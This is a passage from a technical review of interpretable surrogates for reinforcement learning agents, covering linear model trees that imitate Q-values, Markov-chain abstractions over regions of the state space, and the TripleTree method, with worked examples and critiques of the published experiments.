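CART's results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. On Mountain Car, CART scores within 3 points of the Linear Model U-Tree and more than 21 points above the M5 model tree. CART and M5 both ignore the order of the records, so the order cannot explain why CART scores so much higher than M5. The explanation is also hardly needed on Cart Pole, where the Linear Model U-Tree has both the lowest error and the highest score. The published table gives no spread for the scores, so we can't tell whether the 3-point difference between CART and the Linear Model U-Tree is real.

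Liu and colleagues did not report two simple experiments that would have tested their explanation. If the order of the training records matters, the Linear Model U-Tree should play worse when trained on shuffled records, and M5 should play better when trained on the finished network's games. They considered M5 inapplicable to active play because it needs all its data at once, but a file of 30,000 stored transitions would have been smaller than the one they gave it for Mountain Car. Their explanation is plausible, but the data do not establish it. They say further work on the choice of training states might clarify the difference.

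### Feature influence and extracted rules

A reader can use the tree to find out which features the network's values depend on. At each node N that splits on feature f, Liu and colleagues compute

influence = (1 + w_f² / Σw_j²) × (reduction in variance at N)

They then add up the results over all the nodes that split on f. CART maximises the reduction in variance, and the bracket increases this reduction in proportion to the feature's share of the squared weights in the node's linear formula. Suppose a split on velocity reduces the variance by 16, and the formula has a weight of 3 for velocity and 1 for position. Velocity's share is 9/10, so the influence is 1.9 × 16 = 30.4. A split on position with the same reduction would score 1.1 × 16 = 17.6.

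On Mountain Car, velocity has an influence of 377 and position 171. On Cart Pole, the pole's angle has the most influence, at about 30,500, compared with 8,100 for the cart's velocity. Liu and colleagues note that these rankings match the usual understanding of both tasks. The figures are comparable only within a task, since they grow with the variance of the Q-values. The weights also depend on units, so measuring velocity on a different scale would change its share of the weight, although this can at most double a feature's influence. A larger limitation is that a feature has zero influence if the tree never splits on it, even if it has a large weight in every leaf.

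The tree also yields rules, each of which describes one region and gives the average Q-value of every action there. One Mountain Car rule covers a car on the left slope that is still rolling left but has almost stopped. Pushing right has the highest value, −29.4, because it starts the car's run down into the valley. Another rule covers a car moving left faster near the top of the left slope. Here pushing left is best, at −25.2, because climbing higher stores energy for the final run.

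A policy-only tree could have supplied the two actions, but the values also show that the second car is in a better position than the first, even though it is moving away from the goal, and roughly how much better. Each step subtracts a point, so a value of −29.4 corresponds to at least 29 more steps. These rules simplify the tree they come from by replacing the linear formula in each leaf with an average, so the errors in the table above don't apply to them.

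### Reading a tree with over 400 leaves

The Linear Model U-Tree had 453 leaves on Mountain Car and 416 on Cart Pole when trained through active play, and over 600 on each when trained on training records. The M5 model tree had only 240 leaves on Mountain Car and 155 on Cart Pole.

In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) distinguish between kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it, and decomposable if a person can understand every part without extra tools. They considered their tree, which had 681 leaves at depths from 5 to 15, decomposable but not simulatable. A follow-up, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022), adds that smaller parts of the same tree are still simulatable.

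If the Mountain Car tree is reasonably balanced, a reader can trace one state through about nine comparisons to a formula with two features in a minute or so. To understand how value varies across the whole state space, the reader would need to understand 453 such formulas, even though the task has only two state variables. Roth and colleagues cite Donald Michie's reports from the 1980s that chess experts struggled to understand a program whose full explanation was a complex decision tree.

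On Flappy Bird, even the individual leaves are unreadable. Each leaf's formula has a weight for every feature, and Liu and colleagues count 6,400 features. The tree grown from training records had about 579 leaves and therefore some 3.7 million weights, more than twice as many as the 2015 DQN had parameters. They instead highlight the pixels with above-average influence. Many of these are at the top left, where the bird usually is, which confirms that the network locates the bird but shows little about how it values a position.

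### Copying values from hockey and soccer

*Cracking the Black Box* (Sun, Davis and colleagues, 2020) used linear model trees to imitate a network trained on records of professional ice hockey and soccer matches. For each situation and action, the network estimates the probabilities that the home team scores next, that the away team does, and that neither scores again. Human players, not the network, chose the actions in the records, so the values describe how professional teams play.

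Standard tree software ran out of memory on the two datasets, which contain more than seven million events. Recomputing the variance for every possible cut would also be very slow. Sun and colleagues sort the events by a feature and keep running totals, which give the variance on both sides of every cut in a single pass. An even faster method fits two joined line segments to the data and cuts where they meet. Sun and colleagues also added the pruning that Liu and colleagues had left for future work, which removes a split when the gain in accuracy does not justify the extra weights.

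Professional players rarely shoot from hopeless positions, so match records contain few examples of bad shots. To fill this gap, Sun and colleagues used the network to estimate the value of shooting in situations where the player had done something else. The tree could then learn how much distance from the goal matters. Match records cannot confirm these labels, however, and if the network is wrong about shots that nobody takes, the tree will copy the mistake.

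With the fastest method, the tree's values correlated with the network's at 0.987 to 0.997 for shots and passes in both sports. The correlation was lower for an action's impact, which is the change in value from the previous event to the current one, and fell to 0.82 for soccer passes. This drop is expected because subtracting two similar values leaves a small difference but doesn't remove their errors.

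The most convincing result is that a tree helped reveal a mistake in the hockey network. The tree copied an early version of the network and split repeatedly on how long an event had lasted, which hockey experts found odd. Sun and colleagues investigated and found that their data processing had leaked information into the duration feature, making it correlate strongly with the Q-values. The experts did not need to read the whole tree to see the problem, which matters because the trees in this study were also large. In the published hockey tree for shots, the ten most important features alone account for 725 splits.

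The experts also could not have found the fault by examining a tree of the players' actions, because the leak affected only the network's values. Other splits require more caution. The soccer tree for shots first splits on whether the shot was blocked, which a player can't know before shooting, so this split helps explain a value afterward but doesn't help anyone decide whether to shoot.

### Smaller trees from better cuts

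Jhunjhunwala, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Policy Extraction via Online Q-Value Distillation*, reduced the number of leaves by using Q-BSP (binary space partitioning) trees, which can cut diagonally through two features at once, unlike CART. Each leaf again holds a single number, and each action has its own tree. At each stage, the training algorithm makes several randomly altered copies of a tree, scores them, and chooses one to continue with, favouring the better ones.

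The score combines how closely the tree matches the network's Q-values with whether the trees together rank the actions in the same order as the network. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues added the ranking because low error alone had not produced high rewards. In some crucial states the best two actions have almost the same value, so a tiny error can reverse their order.

On Cart Pole, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues' tree had 45 leaves and a mean error of 2.2, compared with 416 leaves and 14.2 for the Linear Model U-Tree. On Mountain Car, it had 68 leaves instead of 453, with nearly the same error (0.461 against 0.475). The reduction in size is impressive, but the error comparison is less reliable. They took the Linear Model U-Tree figures from the 2018 paper, and two networks trained separately on the same game can have different Q-values, some of which may be easier to copy. They also claim to outperform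 offline methods such as M5. This claim cannot refer to the error on Mountain Car, where the M5 model tree had already reached 0.183, though on different data.

### Objects instead of pixels

For games with images, *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) changes the tree to split on features of objects. A separate neural network first divides the image into objects, such as the bird and the pillars in Flappy Bird, and describes each one with a few numbers, which the tree uses as its features. One of these numbers turned out to track the vertical distance between the bird and a pillar.

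They also replaced the greedy search with an algorithm that tries many sequences of splits and follows up those that lead to a good tree overall, so it can accept a split that looks poor at first. The algorithm penalises both the variance left in the leaves and the tree's description length.

Their results let readers separate the effects of the two changes. Each cell gives the number of leaves, followed by the reduction in variance in brackets (higher is better).

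| | Flappy Bird | Space Invaders | Assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input, CART | 1,007 (0.085) | 705 (0.050) | 642 (0.048) |
| Object features, CART | 204 (0.082) | 375 (0.052) | 315 (0.057) |
| Object features, new search | 62 (0.085) | 76 (0.054) | 83 (0.075) |

The object features remove four-fifths of the leaves on Flappy Bird. On the two Atari games, they remove about half, and the new search then removes around three-quarters of the remaining leaves. The final trees are at least as accurate as the large ones.

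In a small evaluation, all 12 reinforcement learning practitioners correctly identified what the object features meant, but only four could tell what the highlighted pixels in the older kind of tree captured. Ten of the 12 preferred the new trees. The evaluation didn't include non-specialists, and because the new tree had 62 leaves and the older one had 1,007, it doesn't show whether participants preferred the object features or the smaller size. The new tree also relies on a second neural network to produce its features, and Liu, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these features aren't guaranteed to have a clear meaning in every game.

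Their trees also imitate the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), rather than the value. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior in that state. It helps explain why the agent prefers one action to another, but it omits how well the agent is doing. For the delivery robot about to cross the dry bridge, going forward has an advantage of 0 and waiting has one of −0.8. On the icy bridge, the figures are 0 and −0.2. These advantages leave out the values of the two states, 8 for the dry bridge and 2 for the icy one, which show how much riskier the ice is.

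Saulières's survey includes two Q-value surrogates, the Linear Model U-Tree and the Q-BSP tree. He groups the object-based tree with the surrogates that output actions, although it also imitates a form of value. The most recent of the three trees dates from 2021, three years before the survey's cutoff.

### The return to imitating actions

Later linear model trees have mostly been trained to predict actions rather than values. For example, Gjærum and colleagues built a tree that imitates a neural network that docks a simulated ship. Each leaf has five formulas, one for each thruster force and angle. The tree's average errors were between 7.6% and 9.3% of each control's range, and it hit an obstacle about 3% more often than the network did.

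Getting a balanced set of training states was the hardest part. Gjærum and colleagues let an early tree steer the ship and then collected more data from the episodes in which it failed. The same approach could help a value tree, which also needs more data where values change abruptly. Gjærum and colleagues explain each decision by the share each feature contributes to the active leaf's formula. This measure leaves out the splits on the way to the leaf, whereas the influence score of the Linear Model U-Tree counts the splits but leaves out the leaf's formula.

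Tree surrogates published in 2026 follow the same pattern. *ORCAID* (2026) combines diagonal cuts with a linear formula in each leaf, then merges neighbouring regions and simplifies their conditions into a set of rules. Its trees predict the agent's action, but the merging step doesn't seem to depend on this, so it might also shrink a value tree. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) fits a tree to the forces that a network applies to balance a pendulum. When the tree controls the pendulum, it switches rapidly between pushing one way and the other, while the network's control is smooth. *ReShap* (2026) also evaluates its trees by how well they reproduce an agent's actions and rewards.

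These methods produce trees with better splits and rules than the 2018 trees, but they don't model the agent's expected return. The best published value trees that are both small and closely match the network are still those from 2020 and 2021.

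## Models of movement between regions of the state space

Some surrogates model how an agent moves between regions of the state space, whereas a value tree shows only how well the agent can expect to do from each region. Researchers divide the state space into regions, or abstract states, count how often the agent moves from each region to each of the others, and draw the result as a small graph. The continuous U-tree of 1998 stored similar counts, but the agent used them to compute values for its own decisions.

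### From records to a Markov chain

Suppose a cleaning robot's records include 200 time steps that begin in the kitchen. The robot is still in the kitchen after 150 of them, in the hall after 40, and in the pantry after 10. Dividing these counts by 200 gives transition probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05. Repeating the calculation for every room produces a table with one row per room, which defines a Markov chain over rooms. The chain can be drawn as a graph with a node for each room and an arrow for each probability above zero. If the task has episodes, the graph has one more node for "episode over".

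Multiplying the probabilities along a route gives a prediction several steps ahead. The chance that the robot stays in the kitchen for one step and then enters the hall is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. This calculation assumes the Markov property for regions instead of states, meaning that the chance of entering the hall from the kitchen is always 0.2, however long the robot has been in the kitchen and wherever it came from. Estimating the probabilities by counting transitions does not guarantee that this assumption holds.

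The number of regions also matters. A chain with a single region predicts only that the agent will stay in the state space, while a chain with one region per state keeps all the detail but is no easier to read than the original records.

### Choosing the regions

Researchers have disagreed about what kind of similarity between states should define a region. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) grouped states that the agent's neural network represented similarly. For each of three Atari games, they recorded the activity of the 512 units in a DQN's last hidden layer across 120,000 states. They used t-SNE, which places similar data points close together on a map, to reduce these records to two coordinates, and added the network's value estimate as a third.

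They then clustered the states, assigning each one to the cluster that best fitted both the state and its neighbours in time, so that each cluster would cover an unbroken stretch of play. They tried between 15 and 25 clusters and selected a model using four criteria, one of which compares the values implied by the chain with the network's estimates. In Breakout, where the player knocks out a wall of bricks with a ball, some clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the wall, and others contained states after the tunnel was open.

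Zahavy and colleagues tested whether such a chain could give early warning of a bad game. They built one from 100 games and refitted its probabilities separately to the best and the worst of them. They then followed 60 new games and "ejected" the agent once its moves became more likely under the worst-game chain than under the best-game chain. Games with no ejection earned 36% more than the average of all 60 in Breakout, 20% more in Seaquest and 4.7% more in Pacman. The chain therefore picked up signs of poor play, but nobody took over the ejected games, so the experiment doesn't show how much a human could have improved their results.

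Clusters of neural activity are hard to describe in words. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, instead defined regions by conditions on the state's features, which must all be yes-or-no. Their abstract policy graphs begin with one region for each action the agent takes. The algorithm then splits a region on the feature that matters most to the agent's value function, where a feature's importance is the size of

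(q₀ − q₁) √(p₀p₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the region's states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the fractions of the region's states in those two groups. If half the states have the feature and the averages are −8 and −4, the importance is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Splitting continues until no feature in any region has an importance above a threshold.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on a simulated workshop in which an agent makes items from other items. The state is a list of the items in stock, so each additional item type doubles the number of states. As the number of states rose from 32 to more than a billion, the graph grew proportionally less than the number of item types. The training sample grew much faster, because it had half as many transitions as there were states in which the task was unfinished. For the largest workshop, this was about 268 million transitions.

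*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) needed fewer than 500 recorded time steps. It adds artificial points spread evenly through the space and trains a decision tree to separate them from the real ones. The leaves where real points are dense become the regions. The data include the agent's action and value estimate as well as the state, so states the agent treats differently tend to fall into different regions. Cutting the tree at different heights gives coarser or finer graphs. *CAPS* chooses the height that minimises the sum of an error in the values, the variety of actions within each region, and a penalty on the number of regions. It then labels each region with phrases supplied by the user, such as "on the left slope".

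The published formula for value error compares a region's average value with the discounted average value of the regions that follow. It leaves out the reward for the step, which the Bellman equation includes, so even a perfect set of regions would have an error above zero in a task with a reward at every step.

McCalmon and colleagues compared CAPS with the two earlier methods on five small tasks, using about 2,000 time steps for each. They measured how often the action in the graph matched the agent's. CAPS did as well as the other methods or better on four tasks. On a gridworld, Topin and Veloso's method did best because it could memorise the agent's action in each state. This test covers only the actions, not the transition probabilities. A sample of 500 steps is also likely to miss rare events. If an agent fails once in 1,000 steps on average, such a sample has about a 60% chance of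 containing no failures.

### Regions that show how an agent changed

The graphs above describe one finished policy. Bewley and colleagues designed contrastive spatiotemporal abstraction to compare many policies, such as the successive versions of an agent during training. Each record contains the version number i, a state s and the next state s′. The method uses neither actions nor rewards.

For a given set of regions, N(i, x, x′) is the number of moves that version i made from region x to region x′. Dividing each count by the total number of moves version i made from x gives the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, as for the cleaning robot. Dividing by the total number of moves version i made from all regions instead gives Jᵢ, the share of its moves that went from x to x′. These shares also reflect how often the agent visits each region, and the method uses them to choose the regions.

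Bewley and colleagues wanted regions that make the versions easy to tell apart. They score a set of regions by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much a single move, described only by its start and end regions, reveals about which version made it:

JSD = H(Σ ρᵢJᵢ) − Σ ρᵢH(Jᵢ)

The weight ρᵢ is proportional to the amount of data from version i in the experiments. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 if every move is of the same kind and 1 bit if there are two equally common kinds. The divergence is the entropy of all the versions' moves pooled, minus the average entropy of the individual versions.

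For example, suppose two versions of an agent walk along a corridor, making two moves per episode, and the regions are the left and right halves. The early version moves within the left half, then crosses to the right. The late version crosses first, then moves within the right half. Each version makes two kinds of move equally often, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. In the pooled data, a quarter of the moves stay on the left, half cross and a quarter stay on the right, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. The divergence is the difference, 0.5 bits. Only the moves that stay on one side show which version made them, and these are half of all moves, so the average move provides half of the one bit needed to tell the two versions apart. If the whole corridor were one region, every move would look the same and the divergence would be 0.

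Splitting a region never lowers the divergence. Without a penalty, the best solution would give every state its own region. Bewley and colleagues therefore subtract a fixed amount α for every region after the first. They also group consecutive versions into time windows, because hundreds of separate graphs would be unreadable, and subtract β for every window after the first. With m regions and n windows, the full objective is

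JSD − α(m − 1) − β(n − 1)

The algorithm first divides the state space, starting with one region and trying each candidate threshold on each state variable. It makes the split that raises the divergence most, then repeats the search over all the regions until no split raises the divergence by more than α. This resembles CART, except that CART can score a split using only the rows in one node, while here a split also changes how the algorithm counts moves into the region from elsewhere.

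It then keeps the regions fixed and divides training time in the same way. It starts with one window covering all of training and splits it at the episode that makes the resulting windows differ most. It stops when no split gains more than β or when the windows would become too short. Both searches are greedy, like CART's.

### The maze and the lunar lander

Bewley and colleagues first applied the method to an agent that moves a marker through a square maze, 10 units on each side, with two horizontal walls at heights 3 and 7. The agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for entering a penalty zone. It trained for 750 episodes and updated its policy once per episode. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the algorithm produced 12 abstract states and 10 time windows.

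The first split fell at height 3 and the third at height 7, where the walls are. The algorithm had no map of the maze, so it found the walls only because the agent's ability to get past them changed during training. Many window boundaries also coincided with jumps or turns in the agent's reward, although the algorithm did not use the reward.

The graphs show what the agent learned. By the last window, there are fewer arrows, and moves towards the goal are more common than in the third window. By then, the agent is in the bottom-left corner only if an episode starts there. In the sixth window, one transition near the upper wall briefly becomes much more common because the agent often gets stuck below the wall.

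The second task was a lunar lander with eight state variables: two each for position and velocity, the craft's angle, its rate of rotation, and one contact sensor for each leg. Bewley and colleagues ran 250 episodes with random actions and then 250 with the agent learning. The method again produced 12 regions, with six time windows. All the window boundaries fell in the learning phase, as expected, because the random policy never changed. Eight of the 11 splits used horizontal position or horizontal velocity. The graphs show the craft drifting to the left while tilted too far, then briefly avoiding the left side, and finally landing there, often along an arc.

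The maze and the lander's physics stayed the same throughout training, so any real difference between two windows comes from the agent. This makes the method well suited to reviewing a training run. It is less suited to predicting what the finished agent will do, because it places no boundaries where behavior stayed the same. If every version of the agent had crashed at one spot, that spot might not get its own region. Bewley and colleagues similarly attribute the small number of vertical splits to gravity, which largely determined the lander's vertical motion throughout training. They illustrate what a reader can learn from the graphs but do not test how accurately the chains predict longer sequences of moves.

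Later work has continued to use such graphs, partly for other purposes. Saulières describes ASAP, a 2023 method that forms regions from attention maps, which are similar to saliency maps. Three papers from 2026 use transition graphs to help train agents. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* merges identical states from many runs into one graph to work out which steps deserve credit for a success. *RewardFlow* estimates rewards for individual actions from a similar graph, and *From Connectivity to Rewards* also derives rewards from a graph of states. Merging only identical states avoids most of the errors that come from grouping different ones.

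### How grouping breaks the Markov property

Suppose half of an agent's runs cross regions A, B and C in that order, and the other half cross C, B and A. A Markov chain fitted to these runs gives the moves from B to A and from B to C a probability of one half each. It therefore predicts that an agent that has moved from A to B has a one-half chance of returning to A, although no run turns back.

The error grows over longer predictions. The agent visits A 100 times, 50 at the start of a run and 50 at the end, so the chain gives a one-half chance that a run in A is about to finish.

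| For a run that starts in A | Chain | Actual runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending before it reaches B | 1/2 | 0 |
| Chance of returning to A after A and B | 1/2 | 0 |
| Chance of ever reaching C | 1/3 | 1 |

Each transition probability is correct as an average over all visits to a region. But the predictions go wrong because the agent's direction of travel determines its next move, and the regions are defined only by its position. The full state includes the direction and has the Markov property.

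In 1960, John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the condition for safely grouping states, which they called lumpability. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that this condition requires any two states in the same region to have the same probability of moving to each of the other regions. Region B doesn't meet it because rightward states in B always lead to C and leftward states always lead to A.

Zahavy and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that walks through a maze to a ball and then returns. The outward and return routes overlap, so regions based on position alone mix states from the two journeys. Zahavy and colleagues warn that when a region contains several kinds of state, an agent with an almost fixed policy can seem to choose at random. A reader of the A, B, C graph could likewise conclude that the agent picks its direction at random in B, although its policy always determines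 the direction.

The methods differ in how well they avoid this error. Topin and Veloso's graph would separate the two directions if the agent pushed right on one journey and left on the other, because their first split is by action. It could still merge them if the agent coasted through B without pushing and the two directions had similar values. Contrastive spatiotemporal abstraction would never separate them if every version of the agent made half its runs in each direction, because all the versions would then behave identically and the divergence would be 0 for any set of regions.

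Topin and Veloso tested the Markov assumption by predicting an agent's actions several steps ahead in a workshop environment with 15 item types. The predictions were consistently correct when making an item always had the same result. When the agent lost ingredients at random, accuracy fell steadily with the number of steps but never dropped sharply. They concluded that the assumption was reasonable, which seems fair for the workshop, where the stock list contains all the relevant information and nothing has momentum. Predictions could be much worse for a moving vehicle.

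### Finer regions and longer memory

One remedy is to split the regions further. If A, B and C each become two regions, one for each direction of travel, all the predictions in the table become correct. *The Critical Horizon* points out that a finer grouping can always satisfy the lumpability condition, although it may need many more regions. Going from 12 regions to 24 raises the number of possible transitions from 144 to 576. Four times as many probabilities must then be estimated from the same records, and the reader has a much denser graph to understand.

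Better features can keep the number of regions down. In the maze with the ball, Zahavy and colleagues used whether the agent had reached the ball to decide when to plot its position in a mirror image of the maze. The outward and return routes then no longer overlapped, and ordinary clustering separated them. This worked because they knew what information was missing, which is harder to know for an unfamiliar agent.

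Another remedy is to keep the regions but add memory, so that the next region depends on the previous one as well as the current one. An agent in B always goes to C if it came from A, and to A if it came from C. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) notes that classical physics is approximately Markov when the state covers two successive moments, since two successive positions give an object's speed and direction. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (2026) similarly notes that an animal's next action can depend on its last one, so a reinforcement learning account of the animal has to include past actions in the state.

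The memory has to store the last *different* region. In the maze, the marker moves at most 0.25 units per step in each direction, so it takes at least eight steps to cross a region two units wide. For most of that time, the region one step earlier is the same as the current one and gives no information about direction. Zahavy and colleagues count only moves between different clusters, which makes this kind of memory easy to add. But with 12 regions, a reader would have to consider up to 132 pairs of previous and current regions instead of 12 regions. The model still couldn't reliably predict the moves of an agent that turns according to where it was three regions ago.

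Researchers can check for the problem by counting how often each sequence of three regions occurs in the records that produced the chain, then comparing these counts with the chain's predictions. In the example, the chain predicts that half of the runs that go from A to B will return to A, but in the records none of them do. A large mismatch shows which region to split or where to add memory.

### Why the chain cannot answer what-if questions

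Each probability in a closed-loop chain combines the agent's choice with the environment's response, and the chain contains no information about actions the agent never takes. For the delivery robot on the icy bridge, the chain has arrows to the far side and the river, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, but none for waiting.

Because agents explore, records from training often contain actions that the finished policy would not take. Topin and Veloso discard transitions with such actions so that their graph describes only the finished policy. Bewley and colleagues keep transitions from every version of the agent but do not record the actions, though they suggest adding them in future work. They also describe a "counterfactual review", which takes one episode and changes the region that the agent entered at some point. The review shows which period of training the altered episode would most resemble,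 but it doesn't predict what would have happened next.

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) separately estimates the probability of each action in a state and the probability of each next state given the action. In principle, a researcher could then replace the agent's action probabilities with different ones and recompute the chain. This works if the grouping is lumpable for each action, but it can fail badly if the agent chooses its actions using details lost in the grouping.

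Suppose the bridge is icy on half of all days and dry on the rest, and the robot can see the ice but the regions leave it out. A cautious robot crosses only on dry days, so "forward" succeeds 90% of the time in its records. The graph would therefore give a 90% success rate for crossing every day. The true rate is 75%, the average of 90% on dry days and 60% on icy ones. More records from the same robot would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it, because they would still include no crossings on icy days.

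A region's transition probabilities depend on which states inside it the agent visits. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one grouping of states is compatible with many different abstract models, depending on how much weight each hidden state gets. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that this weighting can depend on the policy and change over time. A new policy may therefore change a region's transition probabilities, even if it takes the same action there, because it enters the region at a different point.

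Answering what-if questions requires records that include the action and cover every action of interest in every relevant region. The agent should choose some of those actions at random, so that the choice doesn't depend on hidden details such as ice. This can take a lot of data. Estimating a transition probability of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.05 takes 96 trials of the action, so an agent that tries the action at random on 1% of its visits would need about 9,600 visits to that one region.

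Random trials also miss states that only the alternative policy would reach, and these trials may be too dangerous outside a simulator. Where a safe trial is possible, the most direct solution is to run the alternative policy and record its moves. Contrastive spatiotemporal abstraction can then compare the two policies, since it works for any set of policies, not just successive versions of one agent.

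## One tree for actions, values and state changes

A reader who wants both a value tree and a transition graph has to learn two sets of regions. TripleTree, released in 2020 and published in its final form at the AAAI conference in 2021, uses one set. Each leaf predicts the agent's action, its return and the change in state, and stores the probabilities of moving to other leaves.

Bewley and Lawry took the idea from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed that people reason with convex regions of a space of observations. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The observations within each region should also resemble one another in some important way. Bewley and Lawry cite an earlier tree-growing method from 2010 that combined actions with values and another from 2019 that used state changes, but they knew of no tree that covered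 all three.

### From raw records to three labels

The input is an ordered record of states, actions and rewards, with the start and end of each episode marked. Before growing the tree, the algorithm labels every step with the return, computed from the rewards that follow, and the state change, which is the next state minus the current one.

Strictly speaking, a tree grown only on state changes models the closed-loop dynamics of the agent and environment together, because the agent chose the actions. Bewley and Lawry call it a model of the environment's dynamics.

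### Scoring a split

TripleTree considers the same candidate splits as CART but calculates three reductions in impurity for each one. For actions and returns, it uses the same impurity measures as CART. For state changes, it divides the variance for each state variable by a scaling factor and adds up the results.

The three reductions have different units, so the algorithm divides each one by the impurity of the same label at the root. It then combines them with a vector of three weights, θ:

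score = θ_A (ΔI_A / I_A,root) + θ_V (ΔI_V / I_V,root) + θ_D (ΔI_D / I_D,root)

A stands for actions, V for returns and D for state changes, and ΔI is the reduction in impurity. Setting θ to [1, 0, 0] gives an ordinary policy-only surrogate, [0, 1, 0] gives a value tree, and [0, 0, 1] gives a tree of state changes.

As printed, the formula for scaling state changes divides each variable's variance by its standard deviation σ. The result still grows with σ, so a variable with larger changes counts for more. If the changes in a car's position have a standard deviation of 0.04 and the changes in its speed have one of 0.001, position contributes 40 times as much as speed to the impurity at the root. Measuring position in different units would alter that ratio. Dividing by σ² instead would give both variables equal weight.

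Dividing by the root impurity also fails if a label never varies. In the four-state corridor, where the agent always moves right, the action term would be zero divided by zero, and a user would have to leave it out.

### The same four records under two weightings

A variation on the corridor example shows what the weights do. Suppose the records show a robot at 0, 1, 4 and 7 metres. It accelerates in the first state and holds its speed in the other three, so it moves 1 metre in the first step and 3 metres in each later one. Its returns are still 10, 9, 2 and 1, and the tree can split only on position.

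At the root, the Gini impurity of the actions is 0.375, the variance of the returns is 16.25 and the variance of the state changes is 0.75. The table gives the share of each impurity that a cut removes, followed by the combined score under two settings of θ.

| Cut | Actions | Returns | State changes | Score, equal weights | Score, θ = [0.2, 0.6, 0.2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 0 m | 1 | 0.42 | 1 | **0.81** | 0.65 |
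| After 1 m | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.55 | **0.72** |
| After 4 m | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

With equal weights, the tree splits after the first state, where the robot stops accelerating. One leaf predicts "accelerate", a return of 10 and a change of 1 metre. The other predicts "hold", a return of 4 and a change of 3 metres. The second leaf's predicted action and change are correct for all three of its states, but its predicted return is wrong for all three.

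With more weight on returns, the tree splits after the second state, where the large reward occurs. The two leaves predict returns of 9.5 and 1.5, within half a point of the true returns. But the first leaf contains one "accelerate" and one "hold", so its actions are tied, and it predicts a change of 2 metres, which the robot never made.

If each tree may have a third leaf, both end up with the same three leaves. The first tree next separates the return of 9 from those of 2 and 1, and the second separates "accelerate" from "hold". In this small example, the weights affect only the order of the splits, so they matter most when the tree has few leaves.

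### Choosing the next leaf and counting visits

CART finishes one branch before starting the next, which can waste leaves if their number is limited. TripleTree instead splits the current leaf with the largest total impurity, which is the leaf's number of records multiplied by its weighted, scaled impurity. It stops when it reaches a set number of leaves.

This rule chooses which leaf to split by how impure the leaf is, not by how much a split would help. If the returns in one region vary by chance, the leaves there stay impure however finely the tree divides the region, and the algorithm may keep choosing them while a better split is available elsewhere. The selection rule in contrastive spatiotemporal abstraction avoids this problem by comparing the gains of the possible splits directly.

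Once the tree is complete, TripleTree counts the moves between leaves. It counts each unbroken stay in a leaf once, however many time steps it lasts. The cleaning robot's records included 200 time steps in the kitchen, of which 40 led to the hall and 10 to the pantry. That makes 50 stays, averaging four steps each. TripleTree would give probabilities of 0.8 for the hall and 0.2 for the pantry, and store the average length of the stays that led to each room. If an episode ends inside a leaf, that ending counts as a separate destination.

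Counting by stays suits questions like "where does the robot go after the kitchen?", because a few long stays can't dominate the answer. The probabilities still depend only on the current leaf, so they can be wrong in the same way as those of any other Markov chain over regions.

### Four drivers on one road

Bewley and Lawry first tested TripleTree on a car that drives along a straight road with a wall at each end. The state consists of the car's position, from 0 to 3, and its speed, from −0.1 to 0.1, with positive speeds pointing right. At each step the car accelerates left or right by 0.001. Hitting a wall ends the episode and gives a reward that depends on which wall the car hits. Every other step gives a reward proportional to the car's absolute speed.

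By changing these rewards, they produced four different drivers:

| Left wall | Right wall | Multiplier for speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | −1 |
| −100 | −100 | 1 |

They found each driver's policy with dynamic programming, solving the Bellman equation for every cell of a 30 by 30 grid. None of the four drivers is a neural network, so the road is a test of the tree-growing method on agents whose behavior is already well understood. For each driver they recorded 10,000 time steps in episodes of 100 steps from random starting points, then grew trees of up to 200 leaves.

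In these experiments, weighting the three labels equally reduced accuracy on returns more than on actions or state changes. Bewley and Lawry explain that the return often varies across regions where the action and the state change stay much the same, so splits that help predict the return may do little for the other two. This conflict was greatest for the driver that loses 100 points at either wall. The tree grown only on state changes also predicted actions well, because on this road the action is exactly the change in speed. In a task where the action affects the state less directly, such a tree might not predict actions well.

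Bewley and Lawry tried 21 settings of the weights θ. For each setting, they divided the tree's three errors by those of a tree with a single leaf and looked at the largest ratio. In most settings, this was the ratio for returns. The main exception was when state changes had zero weight, which made their ratio the largest. From plots of these results, Bewley and Lawry judged θ = [0.2, 0.6, 0.2] to be close to the best compromise. They recommend this setting only for the road. Another criterion, such as the average of the three ratios, might have favoured different weights.

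With two state variables, each leaf is a rectangle on a plane, so a reader can see all 200 leaves at once by colouring them. One picture shows the actions, another shows the returns, and a third shows the state changes as an arrow in each leaf. A fourth shows how much the state changes vary within each leaf, and therefore where the reader can trust the arrows. A fifth shows how densely the records fill each leaf.

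Comparing the same regions across several pictures can explain behavior that would seem odd in the action picture alone. For example, in an isolated patch of states, the first driver accelerates towards the right wall, where the reward is zero. It is already moving too fast to stop, so it gains by speeding up and collecting the speed reward until it crashes. The driver that loses 100 points at either wall oscillates around the middle of the road. Its value picture shows high returns in the region where it can keep oscillating and low returns outside it.

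### Returns in episodes that stop after 100 steps

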